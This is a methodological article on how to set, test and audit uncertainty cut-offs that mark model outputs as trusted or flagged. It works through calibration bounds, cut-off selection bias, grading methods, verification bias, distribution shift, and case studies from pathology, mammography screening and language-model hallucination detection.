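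### What the guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees depend on the method used to decide which outputs were wrong. They apply to the error rate of a group of outputs, not to the risk of a single output. In the invented example, a certificate for scores up to 0.4 would apply equally to answers from a range with 2% errors and from one with 8%.

The same applies to **subgroups**, such as questions in different languages. A developer can certify each language separately, but each then needs its own sample. With ten languages and a Bonferroni correction, certifying a 5% target error rate takes at least 104 trusted answers per language, all of them correct.

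The guarantee also doesn't cover data unlike the calibration set, such as questions on new topics or answers from a new version of the model. Even within the calibration set, related examples can invalidate the bound. Fifty-nine correct answers about the same document are much weaker evidence than 59 about different documents, because a model that handles that document well will probably get them all right. Reusing one calibration set is also a problem. If a developer tries five uncertainty scores on it with 20 cut-offs each, the correction has to cover all 100 cut-offs.

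No bound can guarantee useful coverage. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and its score doesn't separate errors from correct answers, every cut-off has a true error rate of 20%. More calibration data will only confirm that no cut-off meets a 5% target.

Better scores can raise coverage substantially. When Vishwakarma and colleagues trained a new confidence score for their image classifier, coverage rose from 2.9% to 50% and error fell from 10% to 3.4%. For the judge on HotpotQA, Badshah and colleagues replaced entropy with a score trained to predict wrong verdicts, which raised coverage from 4% to 44% at a 10% target, again without a correction for the search.

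## Testing whether the labels track correctness

A bound computed on a calibration set is a prediction about outputs that nobody has checked yet, so testing it requires checking some of them. The tester fixes the score, the cut-off and the definition of an error before drawing a fresh random sample. The tester then checks every output in the sample, whether trusted or flagged, and counts the errors under each label.

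Suppose a developer takes the cut-off of 0.4 from the invented calibration set and applies it to 500 new answers. In the calibration set, 28 of the 650 trusted answers (4.3%) were wrong.

| Group | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 320 | 16 | 5.0% | 3.1–8.0% |
| Flagged | 180 | 42 | 23.3% | 17.8–30.0% |
| All | 500 | 58 | 11.6% | 9.1–14.7% |

The error rate is 11.6% across all answers and 5.0% among those labeled trusted. If a program flagged 180 answers at random, the other 320 would contain about 37 errors on average, and between 30 and 44 in 95% of random draws. The 320 trusted answers contain 16 errors, so luck is a poor explanation for the lower rate. But the confidence interval for that rate extends to 8%, so the test doesn't support promising users a 5% error rate.

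Without these comparisons, high accuracy among trusted outputs is weak evidence that the labels work. A trusted group that is 95% correct is useful if the model's overall accuracy is 88%, but not if it is also 95%. The size of the group matters too, since a group with no errors may contain very few outputs.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Many studies use the same examples both to find the best cut-off and to report how well it works. This makes the cut-off look better than it is.

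If ten of 100 outputs are wrong, one missed error lowers Youden's index as much as nine false alarms. A search for the cut-off with the highest index will therefore lower the cut-off to just below the score of another error whenever that adds fewer than nine false alarms. In a new sample, the errors will have slightly different scores, and some will fall below the cut-off.

*Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) measured the effect by simulating medical tests. When the true sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) were both 84%, studies of 40 people reported about 90% for each, and studies of 200 people reported about 86%. Methods that smooth the data or assume a particular distribution were less biased, but they did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

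The same thing happens with real scores. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024, *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*) pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, covering 44,503 people, of whom 10% had major depression. They treated the pool as the whole population, for which the best cut-off by Youden's index was 8 points. They then drew 1,000 small simulated studies from it at each of several sample sizes and chose a cut-off for each study using only that study's data.

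| People per study | Range of "best" cut-offs | Sensitivity overstated by | With the cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2–21 | 6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 5–11 | 1.8 points | −0.1 points |

Estimates of specificity stayed within a point of the true value, but estimates of sensitivity were less accurate because the studies contained few people with depression. Trust labels usually have the same weakness, since wrong outputs tend to be the minority.

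The range of cut-offs is arguably the more worrying result. Only 17% of the studies with 100 people found the right cut-off. Levis and colleagues point out that researchers often explain such differences by saying that each group of patients needs its own cut-off, but all these samples came from one population. The same caution applies to tuning a cut-off for each domain of questions. Cherif tuned one of the cut-offs in *HalluScan* on a question set with five wrong answers, and a different five could easily have changed it.

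Testing on a second set of outputs removes this bias. When examples are too scarce for that, a developer can use *nested cross-validation*. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts and sets one aside. The developer uses the other four for training and, by splitting them further, for choosing the cut-off, then applies that cut-off to the part set aside. This is repeated until each part has been set aside once, so every example is labelled using a cut-off it did not influence.

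Levis and colleagues also recommend publishing the results at every cut-off, so that readers who have already chosen one can find its results even if the researchers preferred another.

### Lung cancer slides

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, applied this separation to images of tumour tissue. They criticise several earlier groups in their field for setting uncertainty cut-offs by hand after seeing the scores on the validation data. Their own networks distinguish two common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The label comes from three steps:

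1. The program cuts a slide into small tiles and runs each tile through the network 30 times with dropout switched on. The average of the 30 results is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty score.
2. It discards every tile whose score is above a tile cut-off.
3. It averages the scores of the remaining tiles. If the average is below a slide cut-off, the slide's prediction is "high confidence".

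Dolezal and colleagues used Youden's index to set both cut-offs within the training data, which came from a public American collection of 941 slides. They then applied the same cut-offs to slides from two outside sources, the Mayo Clinic and a research consortium called CPTAC.

| | Accuracy of standard model, all cases | Accuracy of high-confidence predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CPTAC | 85.3% | 97.5% |
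| Mayo Clinic | 94.1% | 100% |

On the CPTAC data, the error rate fell from 14.7% to 2.5%, whereas random flagging would have left it unchanged. The networks gave 66% to 100% of CPTAC patients a high-confidence label, depending on the amount of training data, so the lower error rate didn't come from rejecting nearly all patients.

The table compares two different networks, however. The 85.3% comes from a standard network that makes a single pass without dropout, which could explain some of the gap. Comparing the high- and low-confidence predictions of the dropout networks is cleaner. On CPTAC, the AUROC for telling the two cancers apart (rather than for telling errors from correct predictions) was 0.99 among high-confidence predictions and at most 0.75 for any network among low-confidence ones. This is strong evidence that the label tracked correctness.

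At the Mayo Clinic, the AUROC in the low-confidence group was 0.94. The network could still separate the two cancers quite well in that group, so many of its flags were probably false alarms. The 100% also needs a confidence interval, because the Mayo data contained only 190 cancers, and a perfect record on that many cases is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2%.

The method failed when one cancer was much rarer than the other in the training data. When the ratio of slides was three to one, the high-confidence predictions still beat the standard model, given at least 200 slides. At ten to one, they did no better than the standard model, probably because 400 slides at that ratio include only about 36 of the rarer type, which leaves few mistakes to learn a cut-off from.

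Dolezal and colleagues also tested the lung network on cancers from organs it had not been trained on. It labelled 66% of 700 squamous cell cancer slides high confidence and got 99.8% of those right. It labelled 59% of 2,456 adenocarcinoma slides high confidence and got 95.2% of those right, while the standard model got 76.3% right across all 2,456.

The network then received 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither squamous nor adenocarcinoma, so both of its possible answers were wrong. It flagged 3,153 of them and labelled the other 862 (21%) high confidence, calling 412 squamous and 450 adenocarcinoma. If all the non-lung slides were pooled, 2,782 would carry a high-confidence label, and about 933 of those (one in three) would be wrong. Nearly all the errors would come from the tumours that were neither type.

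A pathologist would rarely ask a lung model about a thyroid tumour, so one in three does not predict the rate in a hospital. But the problem does not show up in the label's accuracy on the two intended cancers, so testing only on those cancers could not have revealed it.

### Who decides which answers are wrong

Unlike a slide that comes with a diagnosis, a language model's answer usually has no existing record of whether it is correct. Someone has to compare it with a reference answer. Paying people to do this for thousands of answers is expensive, so most researchers use a program. If the program gives a similarity score, they need a second threshold to classify each answer as correct or wrong, which means they are testing the trust threshold against another threshold.

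A popular choice is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer that matches with the share of the reference that matches. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris". One of the answer's six words matches, as does the whole reference, which gives an F1 of 0.29. The reply counts as correct at a cut-off of 0.1 and wrong at 0.3 or 0.5. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists published studies that used 0.5 and others that tried a range of cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0.

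How much harm this does depends on whether the marking errors are related to the uncertainty score. Let *a* be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and *b* the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If, among truly correct answers and among truly wrong ones, marking mistakes have nothing to do with the score, the formula in Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

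When *a* and *b* are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66. Both scores look worse than they are, but the better one still has the higher measured AUROC.

If the grading mistakes are related to the uncertainty score, the order can change. Length is the clearest example. One simple score is based on the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each word is one token with a probability of 0.90, "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 and the six-word sentence has 0.53, so the longer reply looks more uncertain. ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 also marks the longer reply wrong, so the evaluation counts its high uncertainty as a correctly detected error even though the reply is right.

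Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty scores on four small language models and four sets of questions, varying only how the answers were marked. The ranking of the scores changed with the marking method. As a check, they also tested answer length as an uncertainty score. It was competitive with the real scores when word overlap or a similar measure determined correctness, but came last when a language model judged it. Some scores have probably ranked higher in published comparisons because they track answer length.

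Four people judged each of 450 answers so that the marking methods could be compared with human judgment. The two methods that agreed best with people were asking a large language model to compare the answer with the reference and using AlignScore, a smaller model trained for such comparisons. The ROUGE-L F1 measure was very sensitive to its cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between question sets. A version that counts only how much of the reference appears in the answer avoids penalising long answers, but it would accept "Paris, Lyon or Marseille" when the reference is "Paris".

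A score and a marking method can also both depend on how much a model's answers vary. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) draws 20 answers to each question and counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference exceeds 0.3. It counts a question as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of the 20 answers are correct, so a model that gets 17 right is labelled as hallucinating. The scores it combines mostly measure how well the sampled answers agree with each other, and questions with varied answers are more likely to fail the 18-out-of-20 rule, so the labels partly reflect what the scores measure. That may be acceptable for judging questions, but the results don't give the chance that any single answer is wrong.

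Using a language model as the judge is better, but it can have a similar problem. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model also helps compute the uncertainty score, its mistakes can affect both the score and the correctness judgments, making the score look better than it is. They suspect that writing style could have the same effect when the score is the model's stated confidence. They recommend checking any automated judge against human judgments before using it on a new task.

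That check needs to cover trusted and flagged answers separately, because an overall figure for the judge's accuracy would hide any difference between the two groups. Suppose every answer in a test is correct, but the judge wrongly rejects 1% of the trusted answers and 10% of the flagged ones, perhaps because the flagged answers are longer. The measured error rates would be 1% and 10%, and the label would seem to track correctness even though the model made no errors.

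The human judges in this study were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. High agreement with them therefore shows only that a program can match answers to the reference, which may itself be wrong.

### Three labels for a mammogram

The largest test of trust labels in practice comes from breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination independently. If either found it suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

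The AI system, made by the Berlin company Vara, scores each examination for suspicion of cancer, from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). This differs from the uncertainty scores discussed so far because the system treats both ends as confident and the middle as uncertain. Two separately tuned models, each with its own cut-off, produce the labels.

| Label | Examinations | Share | What the radiologist sees |
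|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 262,055 | 56.7% | A "normal" tag in the list of cases |
| Unclassified | About 192,700 | 41.7% | Nothing |
| Suspicious | 7,099 | 1.5% | An alert, but only after judging the case unsuspicious |

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested the approach on old examinations in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. They set the two cut-offs on validation data and then applied them to different women, including 2,793 with cancer and 80,058 without from two sites that had contributed nothing to development. At those sites, the system alone did worse than a single radiologist, finding 84.6% of the cancers compared with 87.2% and producing more false positives. When it decided only the confident cases and left the rest to the radiologist, the combination found 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the radiologist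 alone, with fewer false positives. The system correctly labelled 63% of examinations normal.

Leibig and colleagues also report that the AUROC was 0.982 on the examinations the system decided, compared with 0.951 on all examinations. This improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because leaving out examinations with mid-range scores raises the AUROC of almost any informative score. The comparison with radiologists is more reliable. Vara paid for the study and employed some of its authors.

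For PRAIM, Vara again set the cut-offs beforehand on separate German data, aiming to tag 60% of examinations normal and 1.5% suspicious, and the actual shares were close. The company updated the AI models three times during the study, without using the study's data, so the results average over several versions.

Radiologists eventually confirmed cancer in 45 of the 262,055 examinations tagged normal, or about one in 5,800. Because there were so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly one in 4,400 to one in 8,000. If the system had tagged the same number of examinations at random, they would have included about 1,635 of the study's 2,881 detected cancers, roughly 36 times as many.

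The suspicious label is harder to assess. In the group that used the system, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 9% of the alerts therefore ended in a cancer diagnosis, roughly fifteen times the rate of detected cancer among all the women screened. These were also difficult cases, because the alert appears only after the radiologist has called the examination unsuspicious. The true share with cancer could be higher than 9%, since radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts and most of those women probably had no further tests.

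### Cancers that nobody looked for

The rejected alerts are an example of *verification bias*, which arises when an output's label or score affects whether anyone finds out if the output was right. The same bias affects the normal tag on a much larger scale. A woman got a biopsy only if radiologists suspected cancer, so if the system tagged her scan normal and both radiologists agreed, the study counted the tag as correct whether or not she had cancer.

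The tag may also have influenced the radiologists. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those with an alert. Normal scans take less time to read with or without a tag, so the shorter times don't prove that the radiologists were careless. But if the tag did make any of them look less closely, examinations wrongly tagged normal would have been more likely to go unnoticed.

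PRAIM can be used to look for this because the system scored every examination but showed the result only to radiologists who used Vara's software. An examination is in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists read it with that software, and in the control group otherwise.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls | 1,905 (1.23%) | 1,162 (1.08%) |
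| Biopsies | 82 (5.3 per 10,000) | 86 (8.0 per 10,000) |
| Confirmed cancers | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36 cancers instead of 20. Radiologists who saw the tag may have missed the other 16, but the numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 15. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of these women, which would be surprising if they had cleared the scans without examining them carefully.

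The bigger problem is that radiologists chose the software for each examination and could see the tag in the list before choosing. Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists read all the cases tagged normal in Vara's software and then switched to another program for the rest, partly because that program had better tools for examining suspicious images. If a radiologist noticed something odd in a scan tagged normal and switched programs to examine it, a cancer would move from the AI group to the control group, which could explain the whole gap. Also, only one of the two radiologists used the software in 59% of the AI group, which blurs the comparison further.

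For their main results, Eisemann and colleagues adjusted statistically for the radiologists involved and for whether the system had tagged the examination normal. After this adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss one cancer per 10,000 tagged scans, that loss would be far smaller than the gain of ten detected cancers per 10,000 women. Many of the extra cancers were early growths confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have become dangerous.

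#### Counting cancers found later

A missed cancer often causes symptoms before the next screening. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between screenings an *interval cancer*. PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, long enough to complete the records of cancers that screening had found but too short to capture most interval cancers. PRAIM left those to a follow-up after two to three years. Leibig and colleagues excluded interval cancers, so by definition, two radiologists together had found every cancer in their data.

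In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a later version of the Vara system on Norwegian screening examinations from 2004 to 2021 and counted cancers diagnosed within two years of a negative screening. The radiologists had read the examinations without seeing AI labels. The cut-offs were percentiles of the score, which the researchers could set without knowing who had cancer. This avoided the overly optimistic results that tuned cut-offs can give.

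| | Lowest-scoring 50% | Lowest-scoring 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 21 | 107 |
| Interval cancers | 342 | 625 |
| Cancers per 10,000, screening only | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Cancers per 10,000, both | 7.1 | 10.3 |

Labelling the lowest-scoring 70% negative would have mislabelled 1.8% of the cancers found at screening but 34.5% of the interval cancers. Counting both kinds of cancer makes the negative label's error rate about seven times as high and lowers the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.921. PRAIM's normal tag covered 57% of examinations, which is between the two columns, and its rate of 1.7 cancers per 10,000 is close to the Norwegian rate without interval cancers. The true rate in PRAIM is therefore likely to be several times higher, although the German programme may differ from the Norwegian one.

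Some of the interval cancers grew after the screening and no reader could have seen them, so not every interval cancer should count as a label error. In *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program*, Byng describes 2,396 interval cancers from Germany, of which 374 (16%) counted as overlooked at screening and another 468 (20%) had shown minimal signs. The share that anyone could have seen is probably even lower among the 625 interval cancers in the Norwegian 70% group, because the system had also found nothing suspicious in them.

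A negative label can also be wrong without acting on it causing further harm. Radiologists in Norway had already missed the 625 interval cancers without AI. If nobody had read the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations, the programme would have missed the other 107 as well, and its sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to about 75.3%. Bernstein and colleagues subtracted the cancers that radiologists had missed anyway because a hospital deciding whether to stop reading those scans needs to know that difference, but a woman who wants to know what "normal" means for her needs the figure of about one in 1,000.

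In 12 of the 107 cancers, both radiologists had independently rated the scan at least 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Radiologists would easily have caught these cancers by reading the scans, but the system scored them among the safest 70%.

A randomised trial avoids the problem of radiologists choosing their own group. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which used a different AI system to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a scan, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI and then counted interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. This is good evidence that the system as a whole did not cause more cancers to be missed, but it doesn't give an error rate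 for each label.

### Auditing trusted outputs at random

Most systems that send flagged outputs to reviewers have verification bias by design, because nobody checks the trusted outputs. Suppose a company's language model produces 20,000 answers in a month, of which 16,000 are labeled trusted and 4,000 are flagged. Reviewers find 1,000 errors among the flagged answers, and customers complain about 40 of the trusted ones. The system seems to have flagged 1,000 of 1,040 errors, a sensitivity of 96%.

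The remedy is to check a random sample of the trusted answers as thoroughly as the flagged ones. If six out of 300 are wrong, the trusted error rate is about 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. That suggests the 16,000 trusted answers contain about 320 errors, most of which no customer reported, and that sensitivity is 76%. Sensitivity could be anywhere from 59% to 87%, but even the upper end is well below 96%.

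The sample has to be random, because one drawn from customer complaints may miss wrong answers that look plausible. The auditors also shouldn't know which label an answer received, since they may overlook errors in an answer they expect to be right, as radiologists might with a scan tagged normal. The batch should include some flagged answers so that auditors can't infer the label.

An audit can check a larger share of the answers nearest the cut-off, where errors are usually more common, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose auditors check 200 of the 2,000 trusted answers closest to the cut-off and find ten errors, then check 100 of the other 14,000 trusted answers and find one. Each error in the first group represents ten answers and the one in the second represents 140, so the estimated total is 240 errors, or 1.5% of trusted answers. Dividing the 11 errors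 by the 300 checks would give 3.7%.

More than half of that estimate depends on a single wrong answer. If the auditors had missed it, the estimate would have dropped to 0.6%. Errors that a model repeats consistently can have the lowest uncertainty scores, so an audit that mostly checks answers near the cut-off is worst at finding them. Finding them requires checking more of the answers with the lowest scores, even though most of those answers will be correct.

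In breast screening, an auditor who rereads the same images may miss the same cancers as the first reader, so finding every cancer would take a better test, such as an MRI scan, or two years of waiting. At the Norwegian rate of about one cancer per 1,000 negative labels, an MRI audit of 1,000 women with negative labels would find roughly one cancer. Following all the women through a national cancer registry, as Hovda and colleagues did, is slower but much more practical.

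## Using a threshold on new data

An audit describes a system's outputs at the time they were sampled. Later, users may ask about new topics, a hospital may buy a different scanner, or a developer may update the model. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to set a threshold and the data it is now applied to.

After a shift in the data, wrong outputs may no longer tend to have higher uncertainty scores than correct ones, and a new cut-off can do little about that. If the shift leaves the ranking intact but makes the old cut-off too loose or too strict, a new cut-off fixes the problem.

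### What can change

| What changes | Example | Ranking | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | Hard questions become more common | Can change overall, even if it is the same within each kind of question | Fails if trusted answers to hard questions are wrong more often |
| Relation between score and correctness | Answers scoring 0.3 used to be wrong 5% of the time and are now wrong 15% of the time | Fails only if the order of the risks changes | Usually fails |
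| The model | A new version, a new prompt or compressed weights | Can fail | Usually fails |

When only the base rate of errors changes, a specific correction applies, but in practice the base rate rarely changes alone.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 120 of them wrong, and the developer trusts every answer with an uncertainty score below 0.5. Then the model becomes more confident about everything, and each score falls by a quarter.

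| Answers | Wrong | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 56 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The order of the answers is the same, so the AUROC is 0.77 both times. But with the same cut-off, the number of answers labelled trusted has risen from 600 to 800, and the error rate among them has risen from 4% (24 wrong) to 8% (64 wrong). Moving the cut-off to 0.375 would restore the old labels exactly.

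The rise in coverage from 60% to 80% is the one warning sign here that a developer can see without marking any answers. However, steady coverage doesn't prove that the error rate is steady.

### Nineteen scores on two older models

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested how well cut-offs carry over from one set of questions to another. They compared 19 uncertainty scores on Llama-3-8B, but only 16 of them on GPT-4o-mini because the other three need access to a model's internal state. They set each cut-off using 500 marked answers, then applied it to 1,000 others, and repeated this five times.

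Their measure, *average recall error*, uses "recall" for what is here called sensitivity. It takes three steps:

1. Pick a target, such as flagging 70% of wrong answers, and find the cut-off that achieves it on the calibration set.
2. Apply that cut-off to the test set and record the sensitivity there.
3. Take the absolute difference, and average it over all targets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001.

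An average recall error of 0.25 means that the share of wrong answers the cut-offs flagged was, on average, 25 percentage points above or below the target.

The table gives results for trivia questions from TriviaQA. The calibration questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (also factual questions) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems). P(True) is the model's judgement of whether its own answer is true, eccentricity measures how far apart its sampled answers are, and LARS is a small network trained on graded answers.

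| Score | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini: TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |

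On Llama-3-8B, all 19 scores performed worse when calibrated on mathematics instead of trivia. Semantic entropy and P(True) were equally accurate when calibration and test questions came from the same set, but calibrating on mathematics doubled the error for semantic entropy and increased it sevenfold for P(True). A developer who tested only on questions from the same set would not have seen this difference.

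For GPT-4o-mini, the same shift did not increase the error for 7 of the 16 scores, including semantic entropy, whose error fell from 0.060 to 0.045. This may be due to chance. If only about 40 of the 500 calibration answers were wrong, sampling noise alone would produce an average recall error of about 0.06, and a calibration set with more wrong answers could give a better cut-off even though its questions were different. When Bakman and colleagues instead calibrated on trivia and tested on mathematics, the error rose for all 16 scores. For LARS it rose from 0.025 to 0.395, even though its training data had included both kinds of question.

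A serious limitation of average recall error is that it depends only on the scores of wrong answers. Random scores would do very well on it, because their distribution is the same on every dataset. The measure also doesn't count false alarms, and it penalizes flagging too many errors as much as flagging too few. Semantic entropy's low average recall error therefore shows that its cut-offs transfer, but its usefulness has to be judged from its AUROC.

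### Newer studies

Both of those models date from 2024. Several studies from 2026 have tested cut-offs carried over to new data. None repeats the 19-score comparison, and most use small or older models.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested cut-offs on data with a larger share of hard questions than the data used to set them. The cut-offs were set for a 10% error rate among trusted answers, using multiple-choice science questions split equally between easy, medium and hard. In the test data, half the questions were hard. For Qwen3-4B, the error rate among trusted answers exceeded 10% in 47% of 500 random trials.

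Many of these failures must have been narrow, because the average error rate was 9.9%. The procedure also exceeded the target in 11% of trials without any shift, although it was supposed to do so in at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Another likely cause is that the procedure tries 100 cut-offs and keeps the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the number tried. They also used the uncertainty score itself to define "hard". When a different model's score was used instead, the failure rate was 31%.

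Changing the prompt did more damage. With the original prompt, 7.3% of Qwen3-4B's trusted answers were wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, with the same cut-off, raised the error rate to 20.3%. Answers below the cut-off had become less reliable. The scores had not simply shifted as in the invented example, because coverage fell from 87% to 67% instead of rising with the error rate. A new cut-off lowered the error rate to 6.7% but reduced coverage to 36%. Rewording the original prompt in formal language made almost no difference.

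*SCOPE* (2026) shows that the direction of a shift matters. It uses language models to judge which of two answers is better, again with a 10% target. Cut-offs set on an easier set of comparisons gave error rates of 15–20% on two harder sets. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, the cut-off from the easier set trusted 98% of verdicts on one of the harder sets. Cut-offs set on the harder sets gave error rates of 3.5–6.7% on the easier set, but they were stricter than necessary. One of them trusted 67% of the easier verdicts, when a cut-off set on the easier data could have trusted 98%.

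Cut-offs sometimes transfer well to new data. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), cut-offs set on one collection of long factual answers kept error rates broadly near their targets on another. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, moved cut-offs between datasets 20 times and stayed within its 15% limit in all but one case, which reached 15.5%. The original cut-offs had left a wide margin below the limit, which absorbed much of the shift. *CARE* still recommends recalibrating, because the formal guarantee no longer applies and the borrowed cut-offs are inefficient.

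### Why a ranking can transfer when its cut-off doesn't

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) report much more encouraging results in *FLaG*. They trained a detector of wrong answers on a language model's internal states and token probabilities. Its AUROC on new question sets was usually close to its AUROC on the set it was trained on. The AUROC also stayed above 0.72 when they moved the detector from one language model to another.

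This is consistent with Bakman and colleagues' findings, because AUROC depends only on how the new scores rank against each other, whereas a carried-over cut-off is a fixed number chosen on the old data. Adding 0.3 to every new score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the old cut-off might flag nearly everything.

Ye and colleagues train their detector in a way that makes such a slide quite possible. The main training objective rewards it for scoring a correct answer above a wrong one, and only the difference between the two scores counts. That objective doesn't require a score of 0 to mean the same thing for trivia as for questions about a passage. They report only AUROC for their transfer tests, which doesn't show how an old cut-off would have performed.

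Rankings don't always transfer well either. Preiß's master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), found that similar detectors did not generalise across three benchmarks. Some of that failure may be due to the cut-off, because the thesis reports F1 scores, which depend on one. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a score whose meaning changed on new data. One version of its method learned to use token probabilities to predict how often a model's answers agree. It was well calibrated on familiar data, but did worse than the raw probabilities on a different set of mathematics problems.

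### Slides from another country

In pathology, Dolezal and colleagues' labels worked well on lung cancer slides from two outside sources. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues had more mixed results in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (2022). They trained networks on slides from two Dutch centres to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, then tested them on slides from a Swedish centre.

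The basic network was about as accurate in Sweden as in the Netherlands, classifying about 92% and 91% of image patches correctly. But its errors were harder to detect in Sweden, which a hospital would have missed if it had checked only accuracy. The AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions fell from 0.818 to 0.791 for a score based on the average prediction of five networks. For a score based on mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, it fell from 0.828 to 0.769. The score that needs the least computation, taken from a single network's output, fell only from 0.798 to 0.779, so it was better than the mutual information score in Sweden, though it had been worse in the Netherlands.

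The type of cancer mattered much more than the country. On Swedish patches with ductal cancer, the common type, the network was 94% accurate and the five-network average had an AUROC of 0.842 for detecting errors. On lobular cancer, which accounts for about 10% of cases, accuracy was 82% and the AUROC was 0.678, so the network erred about three times as often and its uncertainty score was worse at detecting those errors.

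That is a problem with the ranking, so adjusting the cut-off would help only a little. The study did not carry any uncertainty cut-offs over to the new data, so the trusted error rate could have changed by more or less than these AUROCs suggest. It also tested small patches, but a doctor needs a decision about a whole slide.

### Missing data and drift over time

Whether a score still works after the data shift also depends on what causes the uncertainty. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) compared two causes using a system that predicts how people will rate films. The score was based on how many earlier ratings the system had for the user or film. In one test, the users were new, so the system had no ratings from them. In the other, the system learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, so tastes could have changed.

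The table gives the typical size of the prediction error, in rating points, after the system declined to make its least certain predictions.

| Share declined | New users, count of ratings | Later ratings, count of ratings | Later ratings, disagreement of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

Declining more predictions kept reducing the error for new users. For later ratings, declining up to 10% of predictions reduced the error, but declining more raised it above the error with none declined. A score based on the number of ratings can make a film with thousands of old ratings seem reliable, even if those ratings reflect what people used to like. Changing the cut-off could not fix this, but changing the score could. When predictions were declined based on disagreement between five retrained models, declining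 more continued to reduce the error, apart from one tiny reversal.

All these differences are small, at most about 4%, and they concern film ratings. The lesson applies to language models only by analogy, but the analogy is sensible. For example, a model may name the holder of a public office consistently and confidently because its training data repeated the name many times. If an election then replaces that person, the answer becomes wrong, and repeated sampling would not detect the change.

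### Repairing the label

Each of the usual responses costs something different, and each restores a guarantee only under its own assumption.

| Response | Cost | What it can guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate on local examples | Marking a local sample | The trusted error rate on local data | Future outputs are exchangeable with the local sample |
| Audit a random sample | Marking outputs regularly | Limits on the error rate in the period audited | The sample is random and the marking is accurate |
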